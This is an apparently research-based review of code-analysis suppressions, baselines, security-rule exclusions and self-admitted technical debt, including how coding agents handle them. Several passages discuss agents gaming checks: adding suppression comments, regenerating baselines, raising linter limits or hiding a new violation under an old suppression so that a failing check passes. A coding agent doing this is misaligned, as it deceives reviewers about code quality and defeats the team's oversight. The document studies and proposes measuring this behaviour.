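*Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and finds that nearly all of them have built-in instructions telling the model not to do more than the user asked. Claude Code's prompt advises against refactoring or "improvements" that the user didn't ask for, and an earlier prompt for OpenAI's Codex tells the model not to fix unrelated bugs. Pi is an exception and leaves this to the user's own instructions.

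This is sensible for most work, but it means a team can't expect agents to reduce its baseline while doing other tasks. A team that wants an agent to repair old violations in the functions the agent edits probably has to say so and show it the list.

### Do agents hide violations instead?

No published work seems to measure how often coding agents add suppression comments, regenerate baselines or loosen linter settings in ordinary work. The closest evidence on settings is the practitioner's account of agents raising a complexity limit.

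Some systems add suppressions on purpose. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts `@ts-expect-error`, a comment that tells the TypeScript compiler to accept an error on the next line. It marks real bugs for a person to review and explains why other cases are harmless. Joos and colleagues likewise tell their agent to suppress false warnings with a comment on the affected line, because a suppression for a whole class could hide violations in code added later. These designs show that agents can use suppressions carefully when told how, but not what agents do to get past a failing check.

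In TypeScript, agents' pull requests are more likely than human ones to use `any` and constructs that ignore type checks. These can silence the compiler much as a suppression comment would, but developers may also use them for legitimate reasons, and they don't involve a baseline.

The larger studies can't show how often agents silence a check instead of fixing the code. By default, ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep ignore violations marked with suppression comments. Unless Liu and colleagues turned this off, their study would have counted an old violation as fixed when an agent only added such a comment, and it would have missed any new violation that had one. *Fixed or Deleted?* made the projects' rule files read-only, so its agents could delete a feature but couldn't weaken the rules.

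Trivedi and Schmitt removed existing suppression comments, along with TODO and FIXME notes, from both the cleaner and messier versions of four projects. In the two projects where the versions' other comments were already similar, the difference in token use between versions stayed about the same. They conclude that these markers have a negligible effect on how agents work. That goes a little too far, because removing the markers from both versions could have changed the agent's behaviour equally in each. The test also covers only markers that agents read, not ones they write.

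Researchers could fairly easily measure how often agents hide violations instead of fixing them, using the public commits that Liu and colleagues collected. They could run the analysers twice on each version, once obeying suppression comments and once ignoring them. If a violation disappears only from the first run, somebody has hidden it. The researchers would also have to record changes to baseline files and linter settings, which the original study left out along with other configuration files. For a human comparison, they could use commits from the same repositories before 2021.

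## What happens to suppressions after they are added?

Developers keep adding suppressions, rarely remove them, and leave many in place after the violation is gone. Most of the evidence concerns human developers, but their suppressions also apply to anything an agent later writes in the same code.

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the comments that switch off Pylint warnings in 46 popular Python projects. It found 7,357 in 6.7 million lines of code, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. Fourteen projects had none, while one, salt, had 3,200. More than a third of the suppressions concerned conventions such as naming, and only 39 concerned security. Another 18.4% concerned code that catches too many kinds of error, which was also the most common smell in the AI-assisted commits that Liu and colleagues studied.

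Hu and colleagues left out suppressions in configuration files, which 26 of the 46 projects used. These could be a large part of the total. *Quieting the Static* examined 1,425 Java projects that used FindBugs or SpotBugs, and found 5,139 entries in filter files, from 168 projects, and 2,329 annotations in the code, from 91 projects. Most of the projects had neither. The study looked at only one version of each project, so it can't show what happened to suppressions after they were added.

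### Following a suppression through a project's history

Hu and colleagues chose ten of their 46 projects for a closer study. A suppression has no name of its own and moves whenever someone adds lines above it, so they followed the line that contained it:

1. They compared each commit with the one before it and noted every suppression that had disappeared.
2. They listed the suppressions still present in the newest commit they studied.
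3. For each suppression from either step, they used `git log` to trace the line back to the commit that added it.

They did this for up to 1,000 consecutive commits per project, which produced 2,146 histories. They checked 20 histories by hand and found no mistakes, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as about 14%.

The number of suppressions in a project generally rose over time, with some sudden jumps and drops. In the dvc project, one commit added 55 suppressions because developers were going through their warnings and suppressed those they didn't fix. The number can also fall without anyone repairing the code. In dgl, it fell from 530 to 230 when developers deleted 199 files, and in kedro it fell from 290 to 105 after a switch to another analyser.

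When developers removed a suppression, they usually did so within a few months, but other suppressions stayed for many years. Some in the code formatter yapf were added in April 2015 and were still there in August 2023. Hu and colleagues also read 23 commits that removed suppressions. Nine removed them incidentally during a larger change, eight because the suppression no longer had any effect, and only five after a developer had fixed the underlying problem.

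Another 23 commits added suppressions, 17 of them along with new code. Suppressions are therefore not mainly a way to deal with legacy code.

### Suppressions that match no violation

Pylint can list every warning it has suppressed, along with the line of the comment that suppressed it. Hu and colleagues used this list to match suppressions to warnings, and called a suppression *useless* if it matched none. Of the 1,873 suppressions in the ten projects, 952 (50.8%) were useless.

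In their example, a developer names a class `code_reader`, which breaks a naming rule, and suppresses the warning with a comment. Someone later renames the class `CodeReader` but forgets to delete the comment. The code now follows the rule, so the comment has no effect.

The share varied from 3 of 104 suppressions in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf, but leaving out yapf lowers the overall figure only to 47%. A suppression can become useless without anyone fixing the code. In 99 cases, the comment referred to a rule called `broad-except`, which Pylint's developers had since renamed `broad-exception-caught`, so the code may still break the rule.

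PVS-Studio's *Comments that outlived errors* (2026) also reports that 324 of 744 suppression comments in the company's own code (44%) were redundant, as were 270 of 2,215 (12%) in Unreal Engine, a large framework for building games. The company attributes the high share in its own code to improvements in its analyser, which no longer raises some of the old false alarms.

It also points out that a comment may be redundant on one operating system but necessary on another, so its clean-up tool deletes a comment only if the reports from every platform show it is redundant. Some of the suppressions that Hu and colleagues classed as useless could also be necessary in a different environment. One developer told them that some warnings can't be resolved for every version of Python at once, so a comment that does nothing under one version may be needed under another.

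Pruning is fairly easy once a tool can find these comments. Pylint was the only analyser Hu and colleagues knew of that could report them, and it does so only if a team turns the option on. PVS-Studio has since added its clean-up tool. JetBrains' code editors have a similar check, described in *Redundant suppression*, which developers can also suppress with a comment.

### When an old suppression hides a new violation

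A useless suppression can start working again. Suppose the `console.log` in `shipOrder` in `orders.js` had a suppression comment above it, and someone later deleted the call but not the comment. If an agent then adds a different `console.log` on the line below the comment, ESLint doesn't report it. The new call doesn't raise the file's count either, because ESLint has already removed it from the results.

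Hu and colleagues looked for such cases in 1,537 histories. For each change to a file, they compared how many warnings a suppression hid before and after. If the number rose, they called the suppression "potentially unintended", because whoever wrote the new code may never have seen the warning. They found 63 cases and excluded four in which a developer had only split one line into several. The remaining 59 suppressions hid at least 184 later warnings.

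| What the suppression covers | Number in the ten projects | Useless | Cases where it hid more warnings later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 104 | 38 (37%) | 34 |
| Class | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 |
| Function | 61 | 29 (48%) | 1 |
| Block of code | 674 | 409 (61%) | 18 |
| Single line | 1,027 | 473 (46%) | 4 |

The last column comes from the histories and the others from the newest version of each project, so dividing one by the other would not give an exact rate, but the pattern is still clear. Suppressions for whole files were rare but accounted for more than half the cases. In one test file, a comment on line 15 turned off a rule against accessing another object's private attributes. It hid three warnings at first and 56 more later, all at least 264 lines below the comment and about a different attribute.

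In 36 of the 59 cases, the extra warnings appeared when someone other than the person who had added the suppression edited the file. The two edits were 231 days apart on average. Hu and colleagues also found that most of the newly hidden warnings were more than 100 lines from the comment. But that finding is based on 1,130 warnings rather than 184, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Six of the 59 suppressions had been useless before they hid a new warning. One was on a method whose arguments had once differed from those in the parent class. A developer switched the code to a different parent class, and the old suppression began to hide a warning on a line nobody had touched.

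Hu and colleagues call their figure an underestimate because they compared only the number of hidden warnings. Like ESLint's count file, their method therefore misses when one violation replaces another under the same comment. They chose it because tracking individual warnings across commits is unreliable.

The 59 cases are only 3.8% of the histories, so most suppressions hid nothing extra that the researchers could detect. There is no comparable figure for agents. An agent that copies an existing function might also copy its suppression comment, which would hide the new violation from the start.

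### Justified exceptions and accepted violations

Some suppressions mark justified exceptions, where the warning is false or the rule makes no sense for that piece of code. Others mark accepted violations, where the rule is right but the developer has decided not to follow it, at least for now. The analyser treats both the same way, but only accepted violations leave the team with something to fix.

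Hu and colleagues looked for developers' reasons in commit messages, discussions and the code itself, and also wrote to 35 developers, of whom 11 replied. For the Python projects, they sorted 206 suppressed warnings as follows:

| Reason | Warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project follows a different convention | 73 | 35% |
| False alarm | 63 | 31% |
| Too much work for too little benefit | 26 | 13% |
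| Misleading warning message | 12 | 6% |
| Correct warning about third-party code | 9 | 4% |
| Unfinished code | 1 | 0.5% |
| Unknown | 22 | 11% |

In the paper, false alarms were the most common reason for suppressing a warning, at 34.4%. That figure includes Java and JavaScript projects by students, who had to explain any warnings they chose not to fix. Of the 53 false alarms in their JavaScript code, 51 came from a single fault in one analyser's handling of the language. In the Python projects, developers more often understood the warning and decided not to act on it. But the Python sample covers only 33 commits, so a few large ones could have shifted these shares considerably.

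*Quieting the Static* found a much lower rate of false positives. Two of its researchers examined 368 suppressions from filter files and 340 from the code, and classed 5% and 4% respectively as false positives. They classed 27% and 34% as technical debt, meaning correct warnings that developers had ignored. The rest, 68% and 61%, were "unactionable", which means the code matched the rule's description but didn't need to change. Many of these were in tests or automatically generated files.

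Much of the disagreement about false alarms probably comes from different definitions. FindBugs warns when a Java class defines `equals`, which compares objects, without also defining `hashCode`, which some collections use to look them up. *Quieting the Static* calls this warning unactionable where the missing method makes no difference, but another researcher might call it a false alarm. The researchers also judged the reasons from the code, without asking the developers.

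The share of accepted violations is more useful for a team that wants to know how much work it has put off. It was 27 to 34% in the Java sample. In the Python sample it was 13% if it includes only unfinished code and warnings that were too much work to fix, or 17% if it also includes correct warnings about third-party code. Both studies therefore suggest that a substantial minority of suppressions are postponed repairs, but most are not.

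An agent that suppresses warnings can blur this distinction. Joos and colleagues had their agent consider whether a warning was correct, whether the developer might have broken the rule on purpose, and whether a repair would break anything. The agent then had to label the warning a true or false positive. A deliberate violation could therefore be labeled a false positive even though the warning was correct.

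A suppression can also hide violations other than the one it was added for. The one-line comment that Joos and colleagues had their agent prefer, `//NOSONAR`, hides every SonarQube warning on its line, including those from unrelated rules. The alternative, an annotation that names the rule, can cover a whole method or class and hide other violations of the same rule there.

A written reason lets a reviewer tell an exception from an accepted violation. Microsoft (2025) added an optional justification to the suppressions in its C++ analyser, which can include the text in its results. The company notes that suppressed warnings can be a form of technical debt and a justification helps a team decide which ones to revisit. Someone still has to check the reason, especially if an agent wrote it, because an agent can easily generate a plausible explanation.

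### Exclusions in security detection rules

The longest study of exceptions over time covers a different kind of rule, the detection rule, which is a saved search for signs of an attack in computers' activity logs. The rule raises an alert when a record matches. If harmless activity keeps triggering the alert, a maintainer can add an *exclusion*, which makes the rule ignore that activity.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of security detection rules. One rule raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables an important scheduled task in Windows. Upgrades to Microsoft's Defender antivirus remove and recreate its tasks, so they set off the alert too. In 2022 a maintainer excluded all accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which are machine accounts, by changing the rule's condition from `selection` to `selection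 and not filter`.

To find such changes automatically, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted three things in each version of a rule:

- *E*, the number of distinct conditions that exclude records
- *W*, the number of values listed in those conditions, such as program names
- *C*, the number of conditions that select records for an alert, ignoring any that match everything

A revision counts as narrowing the rule if

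(Δ*E* > 0, or Δ*E* = 0 and Δ*W* > 0) and Δ*C* ≤ 0

where Δ is the change from one version to the next. Counting the values matters because a maintainer can add a program to an existing list without changing the number of conditions. This accounted for 31% of the narrowing. The requirement on *C* leaves out revisions that make a rule watch for something new and add an exclusion only to keep the new part from raising false alarms.

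Of the 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's logic, 1,642 added exclusions by this test and 304 removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The collection grew during this time, but the average number of exclusions per rule also rose, from under 0.1 to about 0.57.

The test makes some mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 120 revisions by hand and could not decide on 27 of them. Among the rest, 83% of those the test had classed as narrowing really were narrowing. At that rate, about 1,359 of the 1,642 narrowings would be real, and they would still outnumber withdrawals by about 4.5 to 1 even if all 304 withdrawals were real. The test also misses some narrowing. For example, if a maintainer replaces two named programs with a pattern that covers an entire folder, the rule ignores more activity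 but the count falls.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after a maintainer added them. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which allows for exclusions too recent to have three years of data. About half the removals happened within six months and three-quarters within a year.

They describe 86.7% as a lower bound, but their method can also produce a figure that is too high. It records an exclusion as removed only when the rule's counts fall back to where they were before that exclusion was added. Suppose a rule has three exclusions, gains a fourth and then a fifth, and later loses the fourth. Four exclusions remain, not three, so the method treats the lost one as still in force. This could matter because the 1,642 additions were concentrated in 524 rules. However, there were only 304 withdrawals. If each removed a single exclusion, about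 81% of all the exclusions would remain, so the broad conclusion would still hold.

An earlier study of the same rules, *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026), found that roughly a quarter to a third of rules alternate between covering more attacks and reducing false alarms. This is compatible with the finding above, because a maintainer can widen a rule by making it look for another kind of event, without withdrawing any exclusion.

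### Do important exclusions get more attention?

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also tested whether maintainers reconsider exclusions sooner when more is at stake. Sigma's rules carry labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. If only one rule covers a technique, an exclusion in that rule may leave nothing else to detect the attack. The researchers compared these exclusions with those in rules that had a backup:

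| Coverage of the technique | Exclusions | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Only this rule | 71 | 63 (89%) |
| At least one other rule | 1,268 | 1,093 (86%) |

The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.49). Dhananjeyan and Kumaran conclude that nothing in the process gives more weight to exclusions with greater consequences. That is too strong, because the first group contained only eight removals, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also counted the backup rules in place in 2026, which may have differed from those in place when a maintainer made an exclusion years earlier.

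They suggest that exclusions last because an exclusion stops the alerts that might otherwise prompt a maintainer to review the rule and reconsider the exclusion. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the early removals, which happen while the person who added the exclusion probably still remembers it.

### How far does the comparison with code go?

The same explanation could apply to suppressions and baselines in code. A developer has an immediate reason to add an exception, because it removes a warning or lets a build pass. Nobody has a comparable reason to remove it later, and the tool no longer reports the violation.

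Detection rules are a poor guide to the numbers for code suppressions, though, because an exclusion applies to every future event that fits its description, while an entry in an ideal baseline covers one existing violation. The closest equivalent to an exclusion in code is a suppression for a whole file or project. An analyser can also scan the code to check whether a suppression or baseline entry still matches anything. The Sigma repository contains rules but no logs, so its exclusions can't be checked this way, and some of those still in force may be useless in Hu and colleagues' sense.

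Sigma's exclusions also originate differently from baseline entries. Sigma's maintainers seem to add many exclusions in response to particular false alarms. Their commit messages mention false positives, noise or something similar about ten times as often when they add an exclusion as when they neither add nor withdraw one. A team that creates a baseline may record hundreds of warnings at once without looking at any of them. A baseline can therefore contain many more accepted violations, but its entries can also disappear as developers fix or delete old code.

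Another difference is that attackers can read the public rules and exploit the exclusions on purpose. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths by choosing a suitable file name. Developers have little reason to place a violation where an old suppression will hide it, but an agent trying to get past a failing check might do so.

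### What would show that the code is getting worse?

A growing number of suppressions doesn't by itself show that code is deteriorating. If each working suppression hides one violation, which was the usual case in Hu and colleagues' data, the total number of suppressions *S* is

*S* = *U* + *h* × *V*

where *U* is the number of useless suppressions, *V* is the number of violations in a full scan that ignores suppressions, and *h* is the share of those violations that developers have suppressed. *S* can rise because *V* has risen, which may mean that the code is worse. But it can also rise because developers review more of their warnings and suppress the false ones, which increases *h*. And if they fix violations without deleting the comments, the code improves while *S* stays the same.

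*V* also depends on the size of the project and on the rules. A project that triples in size while its suppressions double ends up with fewer suppressions per line. Hu and colleagues' charts of the ten projects show the total number of suppressions, not the number per line, so we can't use them to separate these effects.

In *AgenticTyper*, agents turned on basic type checking in two old JavaScript projects, which revealed 633 errors. As the agents added suppressions, their number rose from roughly zero to an average of 409, because type checking had exposed existing problems. A check after each edit ensured that the programs' behaviour didn't change. The researcher judged 26 of the suppressions avoidable, for instance because an agent had suppressed an error everywhere it appeared instead of fixing its single source.

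To find out whether its code is getting worse, a team could scan old and new versions with the same analyser and rules, ignoring all suppressions, and compare the number of violations per 1,000 lines. It would also have to sort a sample of the reported violations into justified exceptions and accepted violations, because an increase in false alarms doesn't necessarily mean the code is worse. A team that uses agents could also record whether a person or an agent added each suppression.

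Even this would not show whether the accepted violations do any harm. *Which Alert Removals are Beneficial?* (Amit, 2026) took a more direct approach and studied what happens to code when developers resolve warnings. It combined 521 deliberate removals from a randomised trial with 8,245 removals from projects' histories. Some changes that made code less complex seemed to reduce the chance of later bugs. These changes were relevant to 33% of Python files and might lower the tendency to bugs by 5.5 percentage points. A similar study could compare warnings that developers suppressed with warnings of the same kind that they fixed, by counting the later bugs in each group.

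## Do developers pay off the debt they admit in comments?

Developers mostly don't fix the shortcuts they admit in comments, at least in the projects researchers have studied most closely. About half of these comments eventually disappear, but usually because developers deleted the surrounding code or just the comment, without solving the problem. The best evidence comes from code written before coding agents existed, and there is little evidence so far on how agents treat these comments.

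### Finding the comments

Research on self-admitted technical debt (SATD) began with a 2014 study by Potdar and Shihab. They examined more than 100,000 comments from four large open-source projects and identified 62 wording patterns that tend to mark an admission. According to *Beyond the Code* (2020), they found SATD in 2.4% to 31% of source files, and experienced developers tended to add more of it. Time pressure didn't seem to matter, according to the summary in *FIXME* (2022), a study of SATD in code that accesses databases.

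A search for fixed patterns such as TODO or FIXME misses admissions worded differently, such as "this breaks if two people order at once". It also misses admissions made outside the code. *Beyond the Code* examines those in issue trackers. In a survey reported in *Self-admitted technical debt and comments' polarity* (Cassee, Zampetti and colleagues, 2022), half the developers said an issue tracker was a better place to discuss such debt.

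Later researchers trained programs to recognise more varied wording, but these also flag comments that admit nothing. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, used a detector that had scored 0.82 in earlier tests on a measure called F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged comments that are really SATD) with recall *R* (the share of real SATD that the detector flags):

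*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In a manual check of 377 flagged comments, 166 (44%) weren't self-admitted technical debt. Precision was only 0.56, so *F*1 could not have exceeded 0.72 even with perfect recall. The detector evidently did worse on these projects than in its earlier tests, and any count based on it includes many ordinary comments.

### How often the problem goes away too

The best-known study of removal is *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2017), by Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues. They traced SATD comments through the histories of five open-source Java projects and found that most had been removed, usually by the person who had added them. The median lifetime ranged from about 18 to 172 days across the projects. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) reports that study's average removal rate as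 74.4% and its average time to removal as 82 to 613 days. The averages are far above the medians, which suggests that a minority of comments lasted for years.

The 74.4% is probably too high. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, reused the same data and took out duplicates and inconsistencies, which left 2,243 removals among 3,727 comments, or 60%. They then looked at the 1,983 removed comments that belonged to a particular method. In 292 cases (15%), the comment had only moved or changed its wording, or somebody had renamed the class. For the other 1,691, they compared the code before and after:

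| Project | Comments | Recorded as removed | Whole class or method deleted | Method unchanged | Method changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 1,282 | 877 (68%) | 165 (26%) | 109 (17%) | 364 (57%) |
| Gerrit | 150 | 88 (59%) | 23 (32%) | 3 (4%) | 45 (63%) |
| Hadoop | 998 | 306 (31%) | 102 (43%) | 13 (5%) | 122 (51%) |
| Log4j | 113 | 96 (85%) | 38 (60%) | 1 (2%) | 24 (38%) |
| Tomcat | 1,184 | 876 (74%) | 408 (60%) | 50 (7%) | 224 (33%) |
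| All five | 3,727 | 2,243 (60%) | 736 (44%) | 176 (10%) | 779 (46%) |

The last three columns give percentages of the 1,691. Zampetti and colleagues summarise the share that disappeared along with a whole class or method as 20% to 50%, but their own counts give 26% to 60%.

A developer can change a method without solving the problem in the comment, so the 779 cases in the last column aren't all repairs. In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) read 335 of the commits that Maldonado and colleagues had recorded as removing SATD. Of these, 286 had actually removed an admission of debt. In 120 of those cases (42%), the commit solved the problem. In the other 166 (58%), it removed the comment without solving the problem, often by deleting the surrounding code.

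Multiplying these shares gives a rough estimate of how much admitted debt developers had repaired:

0.60 × 0.85 × 0.42 ≈ 0.21

This estimate multiplies the share of comments recorded as removed by the share of those removals that were genuine and the share of genuine removals that solved the problem. By this estimate, developers had repaired about a fifth of the problems they admitted. The two research teams cleaned the data differently, so the figure could easily be off by several percentage points. Both teams also started from the same list of removals in the same five projects, so their agreement is weak evidence about other software.

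Few of the repairs seem to have been planned as debt repayment. Developers mentioned the removal in the commit message in only about 8% of the 1,691 cases. Developers told Maldonado and colleagues that they mostly removed SATD while fixing bugs or adding features, but Zampetti and colleagues could link only 46 of roughly 1,000 removal commits to a documented bug fix. Iammarino, Zampetti and colleagues found in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal and Refactoring Actions* (2019) that refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, was more common in commits that removed SATD than in others. However, the refactoring was usually part of a different improvement that the developer was making at the same time.

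### More recent projects

Selvanayagam and colleagues extended the evidence to late 2025 by comparing 159 projects built around large language models, such as chatbots, with 159 other machine-learning projects and 159 ordinary Python projects. These groups differ in what the software does, so the study doesn't show whether AI-written code fares differently from human-written code.

| Type of project | SATD removed | Median survival |
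|---|---|---|
| Built around language models | 49.1% | 553 days |
| Other machine learning | 53.9% | 401 days |
| Ordinary software | 55.8% | 776 days |

The removal rates are close to the 51% in the five Java projects after correction for moved and reworded comments. The lifetimes are much longer, probably in part because Selvanayagam and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which also counts comments that are still there.

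They also report that the first SATD comment in a file is almost permanent, with a removal rate below 5% in every group. This would be an important finding if correct, but their figures are inconsistent. They detected 14,805 SATD comments in the ordinary projects and report that 55.8% were removed, or about 8,260. Only 432 of those removals were among the 10,359 comments that came first in their file, so more than 7,800 would have to come from the other 4,446 comments. The two rates must have measured different things, and they don't explain how.

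The timings need similar caution. In the language-model projects, the median file reportedly went 1,144 days before its first SATD comment. That is about as long as the oldest of these projects could have existed, since they date from November 2022 or later and the researchers collected their data about three years after that.

### What developers admit about AI-written code

In *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) looked for comments that mention both generative AI and a shortcoming. They searched public Python and JavaScript code on GitHub, from November 2022 to July 2025, for phrases that combine a term such as "ChatGPT" or "Copilot" with a verb such as "generated". This produced 37,234 files and, after they removed duplicates, 6,540 comments. Only 96 also contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. They read all 96 and discarded 15 because the developer hadn't used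 AI or the comment admitted no debt.

Design problems, such as code in the wrong place or a temporary workaround, accounted for 33 of the remaining 81. Another 17 concerned unfinished functions, 17 missing tests or checks, 11 known defects and 3 documentation. Missing tests or checks made up 21% of the 81, compared with about 2% in an older collection of SATD from human-written code.

The researchers also sorted the comments by the role that developers gave to the AI:

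| Role | Comments | What the developer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | 34 | The AI's code may be fine, but somebody still has to check it |
| Source | 22 | The AI's code is wrong, incomplete or redundant |
| Mitigator | 19 | The AI helped with an existing problem, for example by writing tests |
| Neutral | 6 | The AI's role is unclear |

One developer accepted a function from Copilot with "no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for searching text). Al Mujahid and Imran argue that this is a distinct form of debt, because the developer has put off understanding the code as well as improving it. That is plausible, but 81 comments can't show how common it is. Their search also probably favours comments that developers write just after pasting in an answer, before testing it. That alone could explain much of the rise in testing debt.

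*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 89.8% said they regularly verify AI-generated code.

Coding agents also write SATD comments. In *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents*, Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues (2026) studied 525 of them from *AIDev* (2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. The comments were mostly about problems with requirements and design, and they gave slightly more technical detail than comments written by people. Like human comments, they often described a problem without explaining how to solve it. Some were about how to interpret the developer's prompt, which doesn't come up in ordinary human SATD.

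There don't seem to be published figures on how often anyone later fixes the problems that agents admit in comments, or how often agents remove comments that people wrote. Liu and colleagues tracked analyser warnings from AI-assisted commits, but not comments. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 sources on debt from AI-assisted development and found no standard benchmark for measuring it.

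### Comments and baseline entries

Suppose a developer had written this above the `console.log` call in `shipOrder`, in the invented `orders.js`:

```js
// TODO: use the new logger once it can record order IDs
```

The team's baseline also covers this call, as one of the three it permits in the file. The comment and the baseline record the same violation in very different ways:

| | SATD comment | Baseline entry |
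|---|---|---|
| How it arises | Someone writes it about a particular problem | A tool can record hundreds at once |
| Reason | Often, but not always | Usually none |
| Effect on the check | None | Hides the violation |
| Who sees it | Anyone who reads the code | Anyone who opens the baseline file |
| What it can cover | Anything, including missing features | Only what the analyser can detect |
| After a repair | May stay, with nothing to show that it is out of date | The tool can detect that it no longer matches |

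The comment's advantage in the second row is smaller than it looks, because Selvanayagam and colleagues set aside 68 (32%) of the 211 real SATD comments in their sample. Those comments were little more than the word TODO or lacked context.

Comments and analyser warnings also cover largely different problems. Al Mujahid and Imran cite a 2024 study by Rantala, Mäntylä and Lenarduzzi that found a significant relationship between keyword-based SATD and static analysis but only limited overlap. A team therefore can't replace its TODO comments with a baseline, or the other way round.

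The nearest comparison in the studies so far suggests that writing a problem down may make a repair more likely. Maipradit and colleagues found that 42% of SATD removals solved the problem, compared with about 11% of the analyser warnings that disappeared in Li and Yang's sample. But many warnings are false or trivial, and 44% of the comments Maipradit and colleagues sampled asked for missing functionality, which a team may build anyway. Developers are also more likely to leave a note where they already mean to come back. Researchers could separate the effect of the note from the intention behind it by adding TODO comments to a random half of a project's known violations and comparing how often developers repair each half.

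Human habits are also a poor guide to what will happen to the comments an agent writes. In the older projects, the person who wrote a comment was usually the one who removed it, often within months. An agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last one, so it won't return to a TODO unless it happens to read the file again or somebody assigns the work.

### What should an agent do when it finds one?

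The agent building `refundOrder` shouldn't treat the TODO in `shipOrder` as permission to write more code of the same kind. The TODO is an excuse for one call that somebody already considers inadequate, which is a reason not to copy it. No experiment, including Trivedi and Schmitt's, seems to have tested whether a TODO comment discourages agents from copying the code it marks.

Reading the comment as a warning is safer. If a function carries a note that it doesn't handle gift cards, an agent should check whether the note is out of date before calling the function for a refund. Zampetti and colleagues describe a Tomcat developer who deleted a TODO about asynchronous processing as complete without changing any code, apparently because an earlier commit had done the work. In Gerrit, a developer removed a comment about improving the sorting order after deciding that the existing order was reasonable.

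Some comments can also serve as tasks for coding agents. Maipradit and colleagues call a comment "on hold" if it names something the developer is waiting for. In Camel, for example, a developer had copied code from another class and noted that the copy could be removed once a bug in the Spring framework was resolved. An agent could look up the bug and, if it has been fixed, propose the removal. Maipradit and colleagues' classifier identified the awaited condition correctly in 90% of cases, and current agents would probably do better.

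However, only about 5% of the sampled comments described work that was waiting for something. In another 15%, developers asked for clarification, such as why the code measured time in nanoseconds, and an agent may not be able to answer that from the code. Where a comment describes a new feature, the team has to decide whether it still wants that feature.

The repairs can also be large. In 339 of the 779 cases where developers changed the method, they changed more than half its lines. A repair that size in the middle of another task would make an agent's pull request much harder to review, so the agent should usually mention the comment to the team and leave the repair for a separate change.

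The worst outcome is for the agent to delete the comment and keep the problem, as people did in many of the 176 cases where the method stayed the same. Suppose an agent tidies `shipOrder`, deletes the TODO and leaves the `console.log` call. The file still has three violations, so ESLint reports nothing. The baseline still exempts the call, but the agent has deleted the only explanation of why it is there and when somebody could replace it.

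## How does a baseline get updated, and when does it only grow?

A single command can add hundreds of entries to a baseline. Removing entries that no longer match a violation usually takes a separate step. If people skip that step while they keep accepting new violations, the baseline only grows. The check keeps passing because each update accepts the violations that the check would have reported. Several tools make it easy for baselines to grow this way, though nobody seems to have published figures on how fast they grow in practice.

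### Adding and removing entries

ESLint's *Command Line Interface* lists separate options for adding and removing suppressions. `--suppress-all` records every current violation of rules set to "error" in a suppressions file, which it creates if there isn't one. `--suppress-rule no-console` records only violations of that rule. `--prune-suppressions` removes entries for violations that no longer exist and adds none. ESLint recommends using `--fix` with either option that adds entries, so that the linter fixes what it can before recording the rest.

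Oxlint, another JavaScript linter, works in much the same way, though a preview of its documentation describes options to record all violations and to prune, but none for a single rule. PHPStan has one command, which rewrites the whole baseline file from the current errors, so a developer who wants a smaller change has to edit the file by hand.

In ArchUnit, a Java library for testing rules about a system's structure, developers baseline a rule by "freezing" it. The next test run stores the rule's existing violations if the project's settings allow new records (by default they don't). Later runs report only new violations and delete stored ones that no longer occur. Setting `freeze.refreeze=true` makes ArchUnit accept all current violations and report success.

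| Tool | Record all current violations | Record one rule | Remove unused entries | If unused entries remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESLint | `--suppress-all` | `--suppress-rule` | `--prune-suppressions` | Fails, unless told to pass |
| Oxlint | `--suppress-all` | Not documented | `--prune-suppressions` | Fails |
| PHPStan | `--generate-baseline` | Edit the file | Edit or regenerate the file | Reports them, unless told not to |
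| ArchUnit | `freeze.refreeze=true` | Freeze that rule | Automatic | Deletes them, or fails if updates are off |

ESLint exits with code 2 when it finds unused suppression entries. It uses the same code for configuration problems, so an agent has to read the message, which recommends pruning, to know what went wrong. After users asked for a way to ignore unused entries, version 9.28 added the option `--pass-on-unpruned-suppressions`, which lets the run succeed while they remain (ESLint, 2025).

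It matters whether a tool can remove fixed violations from its baseline without adding new ones. In the original design for ESLint's suppression feature, *Introduce baseline system to suppress existing errors* (Constantinou, 2024), developers were to regenerate the whole baseline after a fix, which would also have recorded any new violations. In the later thread for softius's *Introduce a way to suppress violations* (2024), Humni asked for a way to remove resolved errors without adding new ones, and the released version has one.

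ArchTest, a library similar to ArchUnit for the Elixir language, still uses one operation both to remove fixed violations from the baseline and to accept new ones. Its guide tells developers who have fixed old violations to shrink the baseline by running the tests with `ARCH_TEST_UPDATE_FREEZE=true`. According to the reference page for ArchTest's freezing module, this setting overwrites the baseline with the current violations. An agent that fixes two old violations, adds a new one and then follows the guide could therefore accept the new violation, and the baseline would still be one entry shorter.

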